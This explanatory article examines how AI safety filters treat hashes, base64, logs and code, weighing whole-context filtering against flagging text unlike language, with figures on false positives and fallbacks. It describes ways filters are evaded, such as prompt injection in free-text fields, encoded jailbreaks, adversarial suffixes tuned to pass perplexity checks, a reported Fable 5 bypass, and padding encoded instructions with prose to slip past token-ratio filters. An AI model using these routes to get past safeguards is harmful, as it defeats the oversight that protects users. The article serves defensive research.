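# How AI safety filters should treat hashes, encodings, logs and other machine-generated data

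## How filters and language models see machine-generated data

A safety filter for a language model is an automated check, usually a small classifier, that scans text entering or leaving the model and can block it. Developers have trained many of these filters mostly on prose. But much of the text that AI agents (language models that act by running commands and other software tools) work with is machine-generated data, such as commit hashes, base64 strings, log lines, JSON records and code. Software produces this data, and for the most part nobody wrote it as language. Filters flag harmless strings in it, and they let harmful content through when it arrives in a form they cannot read. People disagree about what filters should do instead, and the answer depends on fairly technical facts about what such data can contain and how a model processes it.

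Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out when a bug first appeared. The agent runs `git log`, which lists past changes to a project in the version-control system Git. For each change, the command returns a commit hash (40 characters, all digits or letters from a to f), a name, a date and the message somebody typed when saving the change. The agent then queries the server that builds the project and receives a JSON record, a nested list of named fields and their values, with a build number, a status and a long base64 string that holds a compressed file. A filter between the tools and the agent has to classify every character of this output, most of which a person would skim.

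The filter's verdict affects more than one step, because whatever it lets through stays in the model's context. *CoACT* (2026), a paper on coding agents, describes a loop in which the agent produces an action, receives an observation such as file content or command output, and chooses its next action from the whole accumulated sequence. In the sessions behind *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of agent runs on scientific ideation, tool output made up 74.9% of messages and 76.5% of characters, while users wrote 0.7% of messages. Those agents mostly opened files and searched the web, so much of that output was ordinary prose. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) also found tool output to be the largest share of sessions with current models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They describe it as a mixture of language,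 code and exact values such as paths, identifiers and checksums. Changing a single character of an exact value can ruin a later action, so a filter cannot safely clean up a string it flags as suspicious.

### What each kind of data can carry

For a filter, the important difference between these strings is what a reader could get out of them.

Out of a hash, nothing. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint that a program computes from some data. Git computes one for each change, and altering one letter of the change gives a completely different result. Nobody can run the computation backwards. Someone who already suspects what the input was can hash the guess and compare, which is how attackers crack weak passwords, but the string itself holds no message to recover. The same goes for a random identifier such as a UUID, which software typically draws by lot so that no two records share one. (In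 content moderation people also speak of hash matching, where a platform compares fingerprints of uploaded images with a list of known illegal ones. That is a different subject. A hash here is a string that an agent reads.)

An encoding can look like a hash, but anyone can reverse it without a key. It rewrites data in another alphabet. Hexadecimal writes each byte as two characters, while base64 writes every three bytes, or 24 bits, as four characters of 6 bits each. The word "cat" becomes `636174` in hexadecimal and `Y2F0` in base64. Programs use base64 to send pictures, certificates and compressed files through channels that accept only text, so most of it is innocent, but it can carry any content. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) notes that language models can often interpret encoded text that the filter in front of them fails to handle.

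Encrypted data also contains a message, but it looks like random bytes to anyone without the key. Software that has to send it as text commonly encodes it in base64, and decoding the base64 only recovers those random-looking bytes. A filter without the key can't read the data any more than it could read a random identifier, even though the data contains a message. If an attacker has also given the agent the key, the agent could in principle read what the filter could not.

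Records, logs and code make up much of the bulk. They have a fixed structure around free-text fields, which can hold any wording and which an outsider may be able to write. In the `git log` example, software supplies the hash, but whoever saved the change writes the message. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, built a test around such a field by appending hostile instructions to product names in a simulated shop's catalogue, reasoning that a marketplace seller writes those names. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in data so that a model will treat it as an instruction. The record containing the altered name is still a regular JSON record.

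Different kinds of machine-generated data can also contain one another or look alike. One JSON record can contain a hash, a base64 string and a free-text field, and a filter that returns one score for the record scores them all together. A string of 64 hexadecimal characters might be a hash, an encryption key or the encoded form of 32 letters of plain English.

### How text becomes tokens

Language models, and the filters built on them, take in text as tokens, which range from one byte to a whole word. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text using a fixed vocabulary. Developers commonly build that vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it for translation to represent words that no fixed dictionary contained.

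The paper's toy example uses a training text that contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The algorithm starts with single letters plus a mark for the end of a word, and counts every pair of neighbouring symbols. The pair e-s occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". Two other pairs are equally frequent and none is more frequent, so the algorithm merges e-s into a new symbol, "es". It then counts again with "es" as one unit. Because "es" comes before "t" nine times, the next merge produces "est", and the one after that adds the end mark. The algorithm then merges "l" with "o", which occurs seven times, and "lo" with "w". After ten merges, the vocabulary contains "low", "new" and the whole word "newest". The only setting is the number of merges, which the person training the tokenizer chooses.

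The tokenizer splits new text into letters, then applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "lowest" does not occur in the toy text, but the tokenizer divides it into "low" and "est", as a linguist would. The same rules divide the meaningless string "tnelowd" into "t", "ne", "low" and "d". The piece "low" appears here because three letters happen to be adjacent, yet a model receives the same symbol for it as for the start of "lower".

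Production tokenizers do this on a far larger scale. The four that Zychlinski and Kainan tested have vocabularies of about 128,000 to 262,000 tokens. Common English words get a token each, but a commit hash does not, because tokenizers merge sequences that recur and a hash has hardly any. Two random hexadecimal digits have 256 equally likely values and eight have about 4.3 billion, so no long stretch of a hash will be frequent enough to merge unless the training text repeats that particular hash many times. The tokenizer instead splits the hash into short pieces, down to single bytes if necessary.

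Some of those short pieces are bits of words. In *Rare Not Random*, Rice shows how cl100k_base, a widely used tokenizer, splits the fifteen characters of keyboard noise "kj2h3f2fuaafewa" into eleven tokens. (Rice founded Gitleaks, a secret scanner, or tool that searches code for passwords and keys left there by mistake.) Seven of the tokens are single characters, and the other four are the pairs "kj", "ua", "af" and "ew". The pair "ew" occurs in words like "new" and "few", and a model trained on prose has learned a good deal about the letters and words that usually surround it. That learning does not apply here because the surrounding characters are random keystrokes.

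Outsiders cannot always check how a model's tokenizer splits a given string. When *The African Language Tax* (2026) compared tokenizers in June 2026, Anthropic and Google offered token counts for Claude and Gemini but had not released the vocabularies, so anyone could find out how many tokens a hash became but not which ones.

### Characters per token, entropy and perplexity

Characters per token, the length of a string divided by the number of tokens it becomes, is high for prose and low for random-looking strings. Zychlinski and Kainan, of the software company JFrog, ran a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech through GPT-4o's tokenizer. It came to 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. Then they moved every letter three places along the alphabet, so that "the" became "wkh". The passage kept its length, and its content could still be recovered by shifting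 the letters back, but it now took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. Rice's sample access key, 24 characters of mixed letters and digits, takes 22 tokens, or 1.1 characters per token, which is about as low as ordinary keyboard characters can go. Some filters block text on this ratio alone, and some secret scanners use it to pick out likely keys.

The number of characters per token varies too much between kinds of text and between tokenizers for the common rule of thumb of four to be a good guide here. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) ran ten tokenizers over eight kinds of text, including essays, Python code, web pages, UUIDs and the digits of pi. For most models, the ratio of characters to tokens varied by nearly a factor of ten between emojis, which had the lowest, and essays and code, which had the highest. It also varied between tokenizers on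 the same text, by roughly 20 to 50% for most kinds and by 100% for digits and emojis, so a filter cut-off chosen for one tokenizer may be wrong for another. Nor does the ratio separate human writing from machine data in general, since Python code scores about as high as essays, and emojis, which people type often, score lowest.

Entropy is the older measure of randomness. It is the average unpredictability of a string's characters, in bits per character:

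H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of the string that consists of the character x, and the sum runs over all the different characters in it. The string "aaaaaa111111" is half a's and half 1's, which gives 1 bit. In "xA9fP2qL0sRw" all twelve characters differ, which gives log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain the unit with a horse race in the chapter *N-gram Language Models* of *Speech and Language Processing*. They calculate how short a message naming one of eight horses can be on average. If all the horses have equal chances, the answer is 3 bits. If one horse has a 1/2 chance of winning, another 1/4, a third 1/8 and so on, shorter codes for the likelier horses bring the average down to 2 bits.

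The formula uses how often each character occurs but not the order of the characters. This makes it worse at detecting strange text than one might expect, as applying it to three of Rice's strings shows.

| String | Characters | Tokens | Characters per token | Entropy (bits per character) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lookingatcomputer | 17 | 3 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| kj2h3f2fuaafewa | 15 | 11 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| sample access key | 24 | 22 | 1.1 | 4.6 |

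Measured by entropy, three English words run together are more random than keyboard noise. Entropy also depends on a string's length and alphabet. A six-character string cannot score above log₂ 6, about 2.6 bits, however random it is. Hexadecimal has sixteen symbols, so a hexadecimal string cannot exceed 4 bits, and English prose, counted letter by letter, also comes to around 4. A commit hash and a page of a novel can therefore have nearly the same entropy. Rice similarly complains that a base64 string, a UUID and a real password may all score alike.

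Entropy works better on large blocks of raw bytes, where the maximum is 8 bits per byte. *Binary BPE* (2025) describes tokenizers for executable files whose developers discarded every block with entropy above 7.0 bits per byte before training. Such blocks are probably compressed, encrypted or random, and have no patterns worth merging into tokens. The differences between the three matter for a filter, because anyone can unpack a compressed file, only someone with the key can read an encrypted one, and a random block has no content to recover.

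Perplexity brings in a language model. It measures how badly the model predicts a text, and it is high for text unlike the model's training data. For a text of N tokens to which the model gives the probability P,

perplexity = P^(−1/N)

Perplexity is, in effect, the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a language with three words, red, blue and green. A model that gives each word a one-in-three chance has a perplexity of 3 on any text in that language. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue", because it gave a high probability to four of the five words. On random hexadecimal digits, taken one at a time, the lowest perplexity any model can average is 16.

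Unlike entropy, perplexity takes order into account, so a model trained on English should predict "lookingatcomputer" far better than keyboard noise. But perplexity depends on the model as much as on the text. Jurafsky and Martin report three simple models, all trained on the same 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, that score 962, 170 and 109 on the same test articles. A routine log line can have a high perplexity for a model that has seen few logs. None of the three measures shows whether a string contains a message, either. A commit hash looks odder than King's speech with its letters shifted, but only the shifted speech contains a message.

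### Where filters sit, and the two kinds of error

A filter can check what the user sends, what a tool returns, or what the model writes, and machine-generated data appears in all three. Users paste crash reports into their questions, and models write code, commands and encoded files. Zychlinski and Kainan mention classifiers for prompts and for responses, such as Meta's Llama Guard. Liu studied filters that screen each tool output before it enters the agent's context. If the filter flags an output, the system either drops it or stops the task and asks a human.

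Filters at this point are small. The fifteen that Liu tested accept between 512 and 2,048 tokens, so longer outputs must be split into segments. At 4.8 characters per token, 512 tokens cover about 2,460 characters, but at 1.1 they cover only about 560. These figures are rough because tokenizers differ, but a page of hashes clearly fills a filter's window much faster than a page of prose.

A filter of this type produces a score, typically between 0 and 1, and flags everything above a threshold. A false positive is a harmless item that the filter flags, and a miss is a harmful item that it passes. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items flagged, and the detection rate is the share of harmful items caught. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither means much without the other, and researchers often fix one of them. For example, detection at 1% false positives is the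 share of harmful items caught when the threshold is set so that 1% of harmless items are flagged.

In a banking task that Liu gives as an example of a false positive, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a one-field record with the message "Password updated." PIGuard, one of the fifteen filters, scores this record 1.00, the highest possible score. A system that drops flagged outputs would therefore fail the user even though no attacker was involved. For this reason, Liu counts a task as blocked if the filter flags any of its harmless outputs.

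One percent sounds like a small rate. Whether it is small depends on how rare attacks are. Let p be the share of items that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Then the share of flags that point to a real attack is

d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose an agent system handles 10,000 tool outputs, ten of which carry an attack, and its filter catches 90% of attacks with a 1% false-positive rate. The filter flags nine attacks and about a hundred harmless outputs, so only about 8% of its alarms are right. For half of them to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Liu also argues that performance at low false-positive rates is what matters for agents, because harmless outputs far outnumber injected ones. Liu's figures at a 1% false-positive rate slightly overstate how well the filters perform, because Liu set each threshold on the same harmless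 data used to test it, while an operator has to choose a threshold beforehand.

False alarms are a bigger problem in long sessions. Sessions in *IdeaTrail* average roughly a hundred tool messages, assuming each session has one system message. If each tool message had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of harmless sessions would contain at least one. In practice, false alarms are probably not independent. A filter that wrongly flags one build record will tend to flag the next, so some sessions would collect many false alarms and others none.

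Misses accumulate in much the same way. An attacker who plants ten injections, each with a 90% chance of detection, has about a 65% chance of getting at least one through, again assuming independence. Liu tested only fixed attacks from public benchmarks and treats the measured detection rates as upper bounds, since an attacker who studied a particular filter could lower them.

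## The case for one filter over everything a model reads

An attacker who can study a filter will look for text that it skips. People who want a single filter over everything a model reads, with no exemptions, worry that attackers will use whatever data goes unchecked, and that one missed attack may do far more harm than a blocked request. They can hold this view without thinking that commit hashes are dangerous.

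A language model reads its whole context as one sequence. It can act on a request for help with malware whether the request appears in the user's message, a comment in a source file, a web page or a note saved from an earlier conversation. If a developer exempts log lines from the filter because logs seem nearly always harmless, anyone who learns of the exemption can write a request into a log, which makes logs less safe than they were before the exemption.

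The argument about cost comes down to a short calculation. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful item and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when

p·M > (1 − p)·B, or equivalently p > B / (B + M)

If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrongful block, the filter should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. In the earlier example, where nine alarms were real attacks and about a hundred were false, the filter is worth having as long as a miss does more than about eleven times as much harm as a wrongful block.

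The AI company Anthropic reasons this way, though without the formula, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Claude Fable 5, because misuse of biology could be catastrophic and capable attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. The weak point of the argument is M, because nobody can measure the harm of a catastrophe that has not happened, and a large enough guess would justify blocking almost anything.

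### What the filters on Fable 5 and Bedrock check

Fable 5, released in June 2026, has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable's much stricter filters allow Anthropic to sell it to everyone. The newest version, Fable 5.2, still has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

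Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, lists four subjects that the filters look for: offensive hacking techniques, much of the biology that could serve either medicine or weapons, attempts to copy the model by collecting its outputs, and a few tasks in building large language models. The filters check "everything the model reads, not just your latest message", including memory, content from connected services, web search results and files. The page warns that content the user never typed can cause a block. These filters look for help that Anthropic considers too dangerous to give, while Liu's looked for prompt injection, or hostile instructions, but the case for reading everything applies to both.

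When one of these filters fires in Anthropic's own apps, the system reruns the request on a less capable model and tells the user. Anthropic calls this a fallback. For Fable 5 and 5.1, biology requests go to Claude Opus 5 and hacking requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

Developers soon ran into blocks triggered by text they had not typed. it-daily, a technology news site, reported that words such as "unsafe" and "hook" in project files could trigger a block or a fallback. Both are common programming terms, and "unsafe" is a keyword in the Rust language. According to Hyrax (2026), the researcher Mike Famulare reported a fallback that may have come from the names of connected tool servers and the vocabulary of the system prompt (the standing instructions that software gives a model). These are users' accounts, and users can only guess which words triggered a filter.

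Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a filter called Bedrock Guardrails that customers can put around the models they use. Since November 2025 it has checked comments, variable and function names, and string literals (fixed pieces of text inside a program) in the same way as other text, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* (2025). The documentation, AWS's *Code domain support*, gives examples of what it detects:

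| Where the text is | The text | What Guardrails detects |
|---|---|---|
| Description inside a Python function | "extract all movies with nudity content" | Sexual content |
| String literal in a Java program | An order to ignore earlier instructions and print the system prompt | Prompt attack |
| A request to test a class, and a comment in the class | Remarks about adversarial attacks and "real red-team testing" | A topic the customer has banned, "Red Teaming" |
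| Comment in a Python program | "this is written by Jeff" | A person's name |
| Variable in the same program | www.amazon.com | A link |
| Request for a login script | "a2dfs23z", given as the password | A password |

In nearly all of these examples, Guardrails finds ordinary words inside code. Only the password looks random, and it is labeled as a password in the request. No example contains a hash, a base64 string or a log, so the documentation shows that the filter reads language anywhere in a program, but not how it handles data that contains no language.

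Some customers would also count a few of these detections as mistakes. The Python function that extracts films with nudity could belong to a parental-control program, and the class in the red-teaming example returns only a placeholder. AWS leaves that judgement to the customer. Its *Build safe generative AI applications like a Pro* (2026) recommends first running the filter in a mode that detects without blocking, then choosing low, medium or high strength based on the false positives.

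### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets Fable's filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so Anthropic accepts a higher false-positive rate in exchange for fewer misses. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Filters make mistakes near their boundary, so moving the boundary further into harmless territory lets fewer harmful requests through. A wide margin also limits the harm from jailbreaks, which are unusual ways of prompting that get a request past the safeguards. Many jailbreaks are narrow and get only slightly past the boundary, so with a wide margin they unlock something that Anthropic had blocked only out of caution.

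Anthropic puts a case from June 2026 in this class. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic says the bypass reached only the margin, not the dangerous abilities behind it. The US government nevertheless imposed export controls after learning of the report, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until July 1.

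The margin also let Anthropic release Fable 5 earlier. Anthropic estimates that waiting for more precise biology filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In the meantime, people with no interest in biology could use the model.

Some work with machine-generated data falls inside the margin. In a later post on its cybersecurity filters, Anthropic sorts uses into four groups, from prohibited to benign, and puts debugging and log analysis in the benign group. It does not intend to block benign uses, and says that any such blocks are likely to be false positives caused by the margin. Anthropic therefore accepts that its filter will sometimes block log analysis that it considers harmless.

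### What the margin cost and how Anthropic reduced it

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had reported. The classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives some idea of the size of the change between the June and July versions. Mercor, a company that runs benchmarks of professional work, found that the score on fault-finding tasks using telemetry, the logs and measurements that running software produces, fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On tasks that involve connecting several services, the score fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%. Office-type agent work hardly changed, going from 43.6% to 43.3%.

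This could be a filter reacting to logs, since telemetry is machine-generated data. The filter could also be reacting to the debugging task, because looking for the cause of a fault resembles looking for a vulnerability, which Anthropic had trained the new classifier to block. Mercor's scores are consistent with both explanations. The pattern persisted in later results from Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs*, where Fable 5.1 was about four points ahead of Opus 5 at connecting services but 4.5 points behind it at telemetry debugging.

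Anthropic's biology filters were much stricter at first. In June, seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested the model on 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test. The filters blocked 43 of them, including all fifteen on high-school biology but only eleven of the fifteen on virology. They blocked none on mathematics, philosophy or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

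In August Anthropic released an update that, in its own tests, cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Anthropic calls the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content the classifier's constitution. Its engineers rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

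This is good evidence that a developer can remove many false positives without exempting any type of data. The new rules distinguish between subjects and purposes. They treat explaining lab results as harmless, so a user who asks what a set of results means is now much more likely to get an answer. The filter still reads the results, even when they are a table of numbers from a machine.

However, the 85% figure warrants some caution. A filter that blocks nearly all biology has many easy mistakes to correct, so one that is already fairly precise would probably gain less from the same treatment. Anthropic also did not publish detection rates from before and after the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filter now misses more.

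A similar change to the cybersecurity filters in September also involved a change of policy. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of the drop came from letting the model look for software vulnerabilities, which the old filters had tried to restrict. Requests to scan compiled programs for vulnerabilities still go to an Opus model. A filter that reads everything can therefore be stricter with one type of data than with another.

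### Why agents pay more

The main objection to this view is that false alarms mostly affect agents. The filter checks only a few sentences when someone asks a chatbot a question, but it checks files, logs and command output at every step a coding agent takes, so false alarms add up over a long session. A flagged item also stays in the conversation, where it can set off the filter again on the next request.

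The published figures for Fable 5 fit this objection. Anthropic said that its filters fired in under 5% of sessions on average, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials ran into a refusal, according to Digital Applied (2026), which cites Anthropic's report on the model. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long agent tasks, the figure was about 35%, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* in the newsletter The Batch. These benchmarks may contain more security and science than everyday sessions do, so machine-generated data need not explain the whole gap.

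LatchBio, a biology software company, looked at when the refusals happen. It ran Fable 5.1 through 10,552 attempts at biology tasks in September, after the August update. On its biosecurity tests, most refusals came almost immediately, which suggests the filter reacted to the question. On the other tests, most came after the model had started work, typically after four commands. In 40% of these mid-analysis refusals, the model had opened an .h5ad file, a format that stores measurements of gene activity in cells. LatchBio suggests the model was reading the raw data just before the block.

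The format of gene data tables probably doesn't explain the filter's refusals, because they depended heavily on the species and the question. LatchBio also reports that Fable 5.1 never refused a task about model organisms such as mice and zebrafish, and that it counted genetic differences without trouble but often refused to interpret human variants. Refusals also varied with the software around the model. On one benchmark, the refusal rate was 16.8% in Claude Code and 49.3% in Pi, another agent program.

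None of these figures is a false-positive rate for machine-generated data, and neither Anthropic nor AWS has published one. The test by seconds0 used only academic questions in prose. Liu measured false positives on tool outputs, but for other filters. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, offers one indirect clue. When Anthropic refuses a request before any output, it still charges for it if the category is biology, language-model development or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, because it measures few false positives in those categories. It does not charge for such refusals in cybersecurity, the category that code and logs seem most likely to trigger.

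Defenders of the broad filter reply that a false alarm does less harm if the user still gets an answer from a weaker model. In the calculation above, a fallback lowers B, which justifies a lower threshold and a wider margin. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Vals AI, shows how much a fallback can help. The firm ran 267 tasks from a newer version of Terminal-Bench with fallback switched on, and Opus models helped with 23 of them. The overall score was 85.02%, or 79.03% if those 23 count as failures. The difference is 16 tasks, so about 70% of the interrupted tasks still succeeded.

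Agents do not always get this benefit. Developers using Anthropic's API have to turn fallback on, or the agent receives a refusal. Anthropic warns them that a model call inside a tool needs its own fallback setting. After a fallback, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour, to avoid paying for attempts that the filter would probably block again. A false alarm early in a long task can therefore leave most of the task to the weaker model.

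Falling back to a weaker model makes misuse less dangerous because that model cannot help as much. But the weaker model may follow an instruction injected into a tool output just as readily, so a filter against prompt injection still has to withhold the output or stop the task.

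## The case for treating text unlike language as a warning sign

A filter can check every character a model reads and still be unable to interpret much of it. If someone encodes a request for help with a weapon in base64, a small filter may miss the forbidden subject, while the larger model behind it decodes the request and answers. Some people therefore want filters to treat any text they cannot read as suspicious, because ordinary users seldom write in cipher and the unusual form is itself evidence that somebody is hiding something.

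Checking whether text looks like language has an advantage over checking it against a list of known ciphers, because an attacker can invent a new cipher but will have trouble making its output look like English. Blocking gibberish also forces attackers to write in plain language, which an ordinary content filter can check. According to *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), filters of this kind have in effect forced attacks to use fluent text. Treating text unlike language as a warning sign also fits well with Anthropic's safety margin on Fable 5, since a string that the filter cannot interpret does not look clearly safe.

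### Perplexity filters

In 2023 several researchers tried perplexity as a defence against a new kind of jailbreak, generated by a program that Zou and colleagues had written. The program adds a suffix of about 20 tokens to a harmful request, then keeps swapping tokens for others that make the model more likely to comply. The search doesn't favour readable text, so the suffix comes out as a jumble of word fragments and punctuation with very high perplexity.

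Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, built two filters against these suffixes. The plain filter blocks a prompt if its overall perplexity exceeds a threshold. The windowed filter splits the prompt into ten-token chunks and blocks it if any chunk exceeds the threshold, so readable text elsewhere in the prompt doesn't offset a short run of gibberish. They tested both with five language models. At most 1% of the prompts with a suffix got past the plain filter, and none got past the windowed one.

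They then assumed an attacker who knows about the filter and makes the program search for suffixes that also have low perplexity. With a small weight on perplexity, nearly all the suffixes passed the plain filter but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With a larger weight, the suffixes stopped working as jailbreaks. Shortening the suffix to ten tokens helped the attacker somewhat, and 32% passed.

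The filters also blocked many ordinary instructions. On average, the plain version blocked about 6% of them and the windowed version about 9%. The windowed version blocked 2.5% with one of the five models and 16% with another. Jain and colleagues concluded that dropping one in ten harmless requests would be unacceptable.

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to measure the perplexity of about 175,000 harmless prompts, 10,000 of them about code. Nearly 90% of the attacks scored above 1,000, but some harmless prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. High scores were especially common among short harmless prompts that contained code, mathematics, foreign words, misspellings or odd symbols.

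Alon and Kamfonas dealt with this by training a classifier on each prompt's perplexity and length. The machine-made attacks are long because they add a suffix to a complete request, while many of the harmless prompts with the highest perplexity were very short. On the test data, the classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks. It caught none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people, which read like normal text. Length would probably be less helpful with agents, since a page of hashes is both long and hard to predict.

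Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter on something closer to an agent's work in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). They applied it to emails that Gemini retrieved for a user, some of which carried an instruction to leak the user's private data. With windows of 20 tokens, the filter caught 81% of the gibberish attacks without flagging any harmless email, and about 90% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It did not do well against attacks in readable English. Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and might cause many false positives. They set the threshold on harmless emails, so their figures do not show how large that problem would be for an agent that reads logs.

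Perplexity filters are still in use, and some toolkits include similar checks, such as LLM Guard's gibberish scanner, which *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests as a defence. But many attacks are now fluent. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of such defences, a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent attacks at any of five thresholds, and 346 of those attacks succeeded. Supporters of the view can fairly reply that content filters should catch readable attacks, but this means that a check on form can only be one part of a defence.

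### Counting characters per token

Computing perplexity requires running a language model over the text. In October 2025 Zychlinski and Kainan proposed a check that needs only a tokenizer, which every language-model system runs anyway. The check flags text that has fewer characters per token than a set threshold.

To set the thresholds, the researchers collected 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets, on subjects ranging from the video game Dota 2 to ethical decisions. They disguised each prompt in five ways: as binary digits, in base64, with every letter moved three places along the alphabet, written backwards, and in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits ("leet" becomes "1337"). This gave roughly 120,000 prompts, including the originals. For each of four tokenizers, they looked for the threshold that best separated the original prompts from the disguised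 ones.

| Tokenizer | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy over all prompts | Harmless prompts flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 1.2% |

The last column is not in the paper, but it can be estimated from other figures there. Zychlinski and Kainan also ran tests that each mixed the original prompts with an equal number in one disguise. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, accuracy was exactly the same, 99.6%, for base64, binary, leetspeak and the shifted alphabet. These disguises look very different from one another, so the mistakes were probably the same original prompts, wrongly flagged each time. Half the prompts in each test were these harmless originals, so an overall error rate of 0.4% would mean the filter flagged about 0.8% of them.

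This rate is more informative than the accuracy, which depends on the mix of prompts. Five out of six prompts in the full test were disguised, so a filter that flagged everything would have been 83% accurate. Almost all real traffic, by contrast, is harmless. Flagging under 1% of English prompts while catching nearly every disguised one is a very good result, particularly for a filter that needs very little compute. The perplexity filters of 2023 did worse, blocking 6 to 9% of harmless prompts, although they faced a different attack and different prompts.

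Zychlinski and Kainan compared the two measures, using small versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma to compute perplexity. Perplexity alone did not clearly separate the original prompts from the disguised ones, but adding characters per token did. Perplexity alone probably fell short partly because some disguises are easy to predict. Binary text contains only zeros, ones and spaces, so after the first few groups a model has few options for what comes next.

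The filter works on texts as short as about three tokens, so it can check a long text in short pieces. This helps because an attacker may put a short encoded passage inside a long readable text, where the readable part raises the average for the whole. Zychlinski and Kainan propose a sliding window, which applies the same test to each short run of tokens in turn. They illustrate it with a five-token window on one mixed text but give no error rates.

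The filter has trouble with Chinese and Arabic. A Chinese character can be a whole word, so even ordinary Chinese has few characters per token, and the filter confuses it with disguised English. The proposed repair uses a second tokenizer, the one from GPT-2, which has very few tokens for other scripts. It splits most Chinese characters into pieces that mean nothing separately, and each piece turns back into at least one character when decoded alone. The three characters 你好吗 ("how are you") become six tokens. Adding up the lengths of the separately decoded tokens therefore gives more than the length of the text:

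Σ length(decoded token) / length(text) > 1

For text in the Latin alphabet, including base64 and leetspeak, the ratio is exactly 1. A low number of characters per token counts as suspicious only if this second ratio is 1. But if a developer applied the rule literally to a whole text, an attacker could get a base64 string through by adding a single Chinese character. The system would therefore need to check the parts of a mixed text separately. Zychlinski and Kainan leave out disguised Chinese and Arabic, such as Chinese written backwards, for lack of evidence that such attacks work.

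### What the same rule does to a hash

All the harmless texts in the main test were English prompts. The test had no separate class for hashes, logs or code, so the filter's accuracy on it does not show how the filter would treat an agent's ordinary data.

Code might do reasonably well, since Roberts and colleagues found that Python has about as many characters per token as essays. Hashes would not do well, because a 40-character commit hash would have to be 13 tokens or fewer to pass the threshold for GPT-4o, and hashes rarely contain enough common character sequences for that. The second tokenizer does not help either. A hash contains only digits and Latin letters, so its ratio is exactly 1, and the filter treats it like base64.

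A filter that averages over a whole tool output might still pass the hash. Suppose the hash takes 25 tokens, or 1.6 characters per token, and the text around it averages 4.8, like King's speech. About 84 characters of that text would be enough to raise the average to 2.92. A commit with a long message would then pass, but one with a message like "fix typo" might not. An attacker could hide an encoded instruction the same way, by surrounding it with roughly twice its length in ordinary prose.

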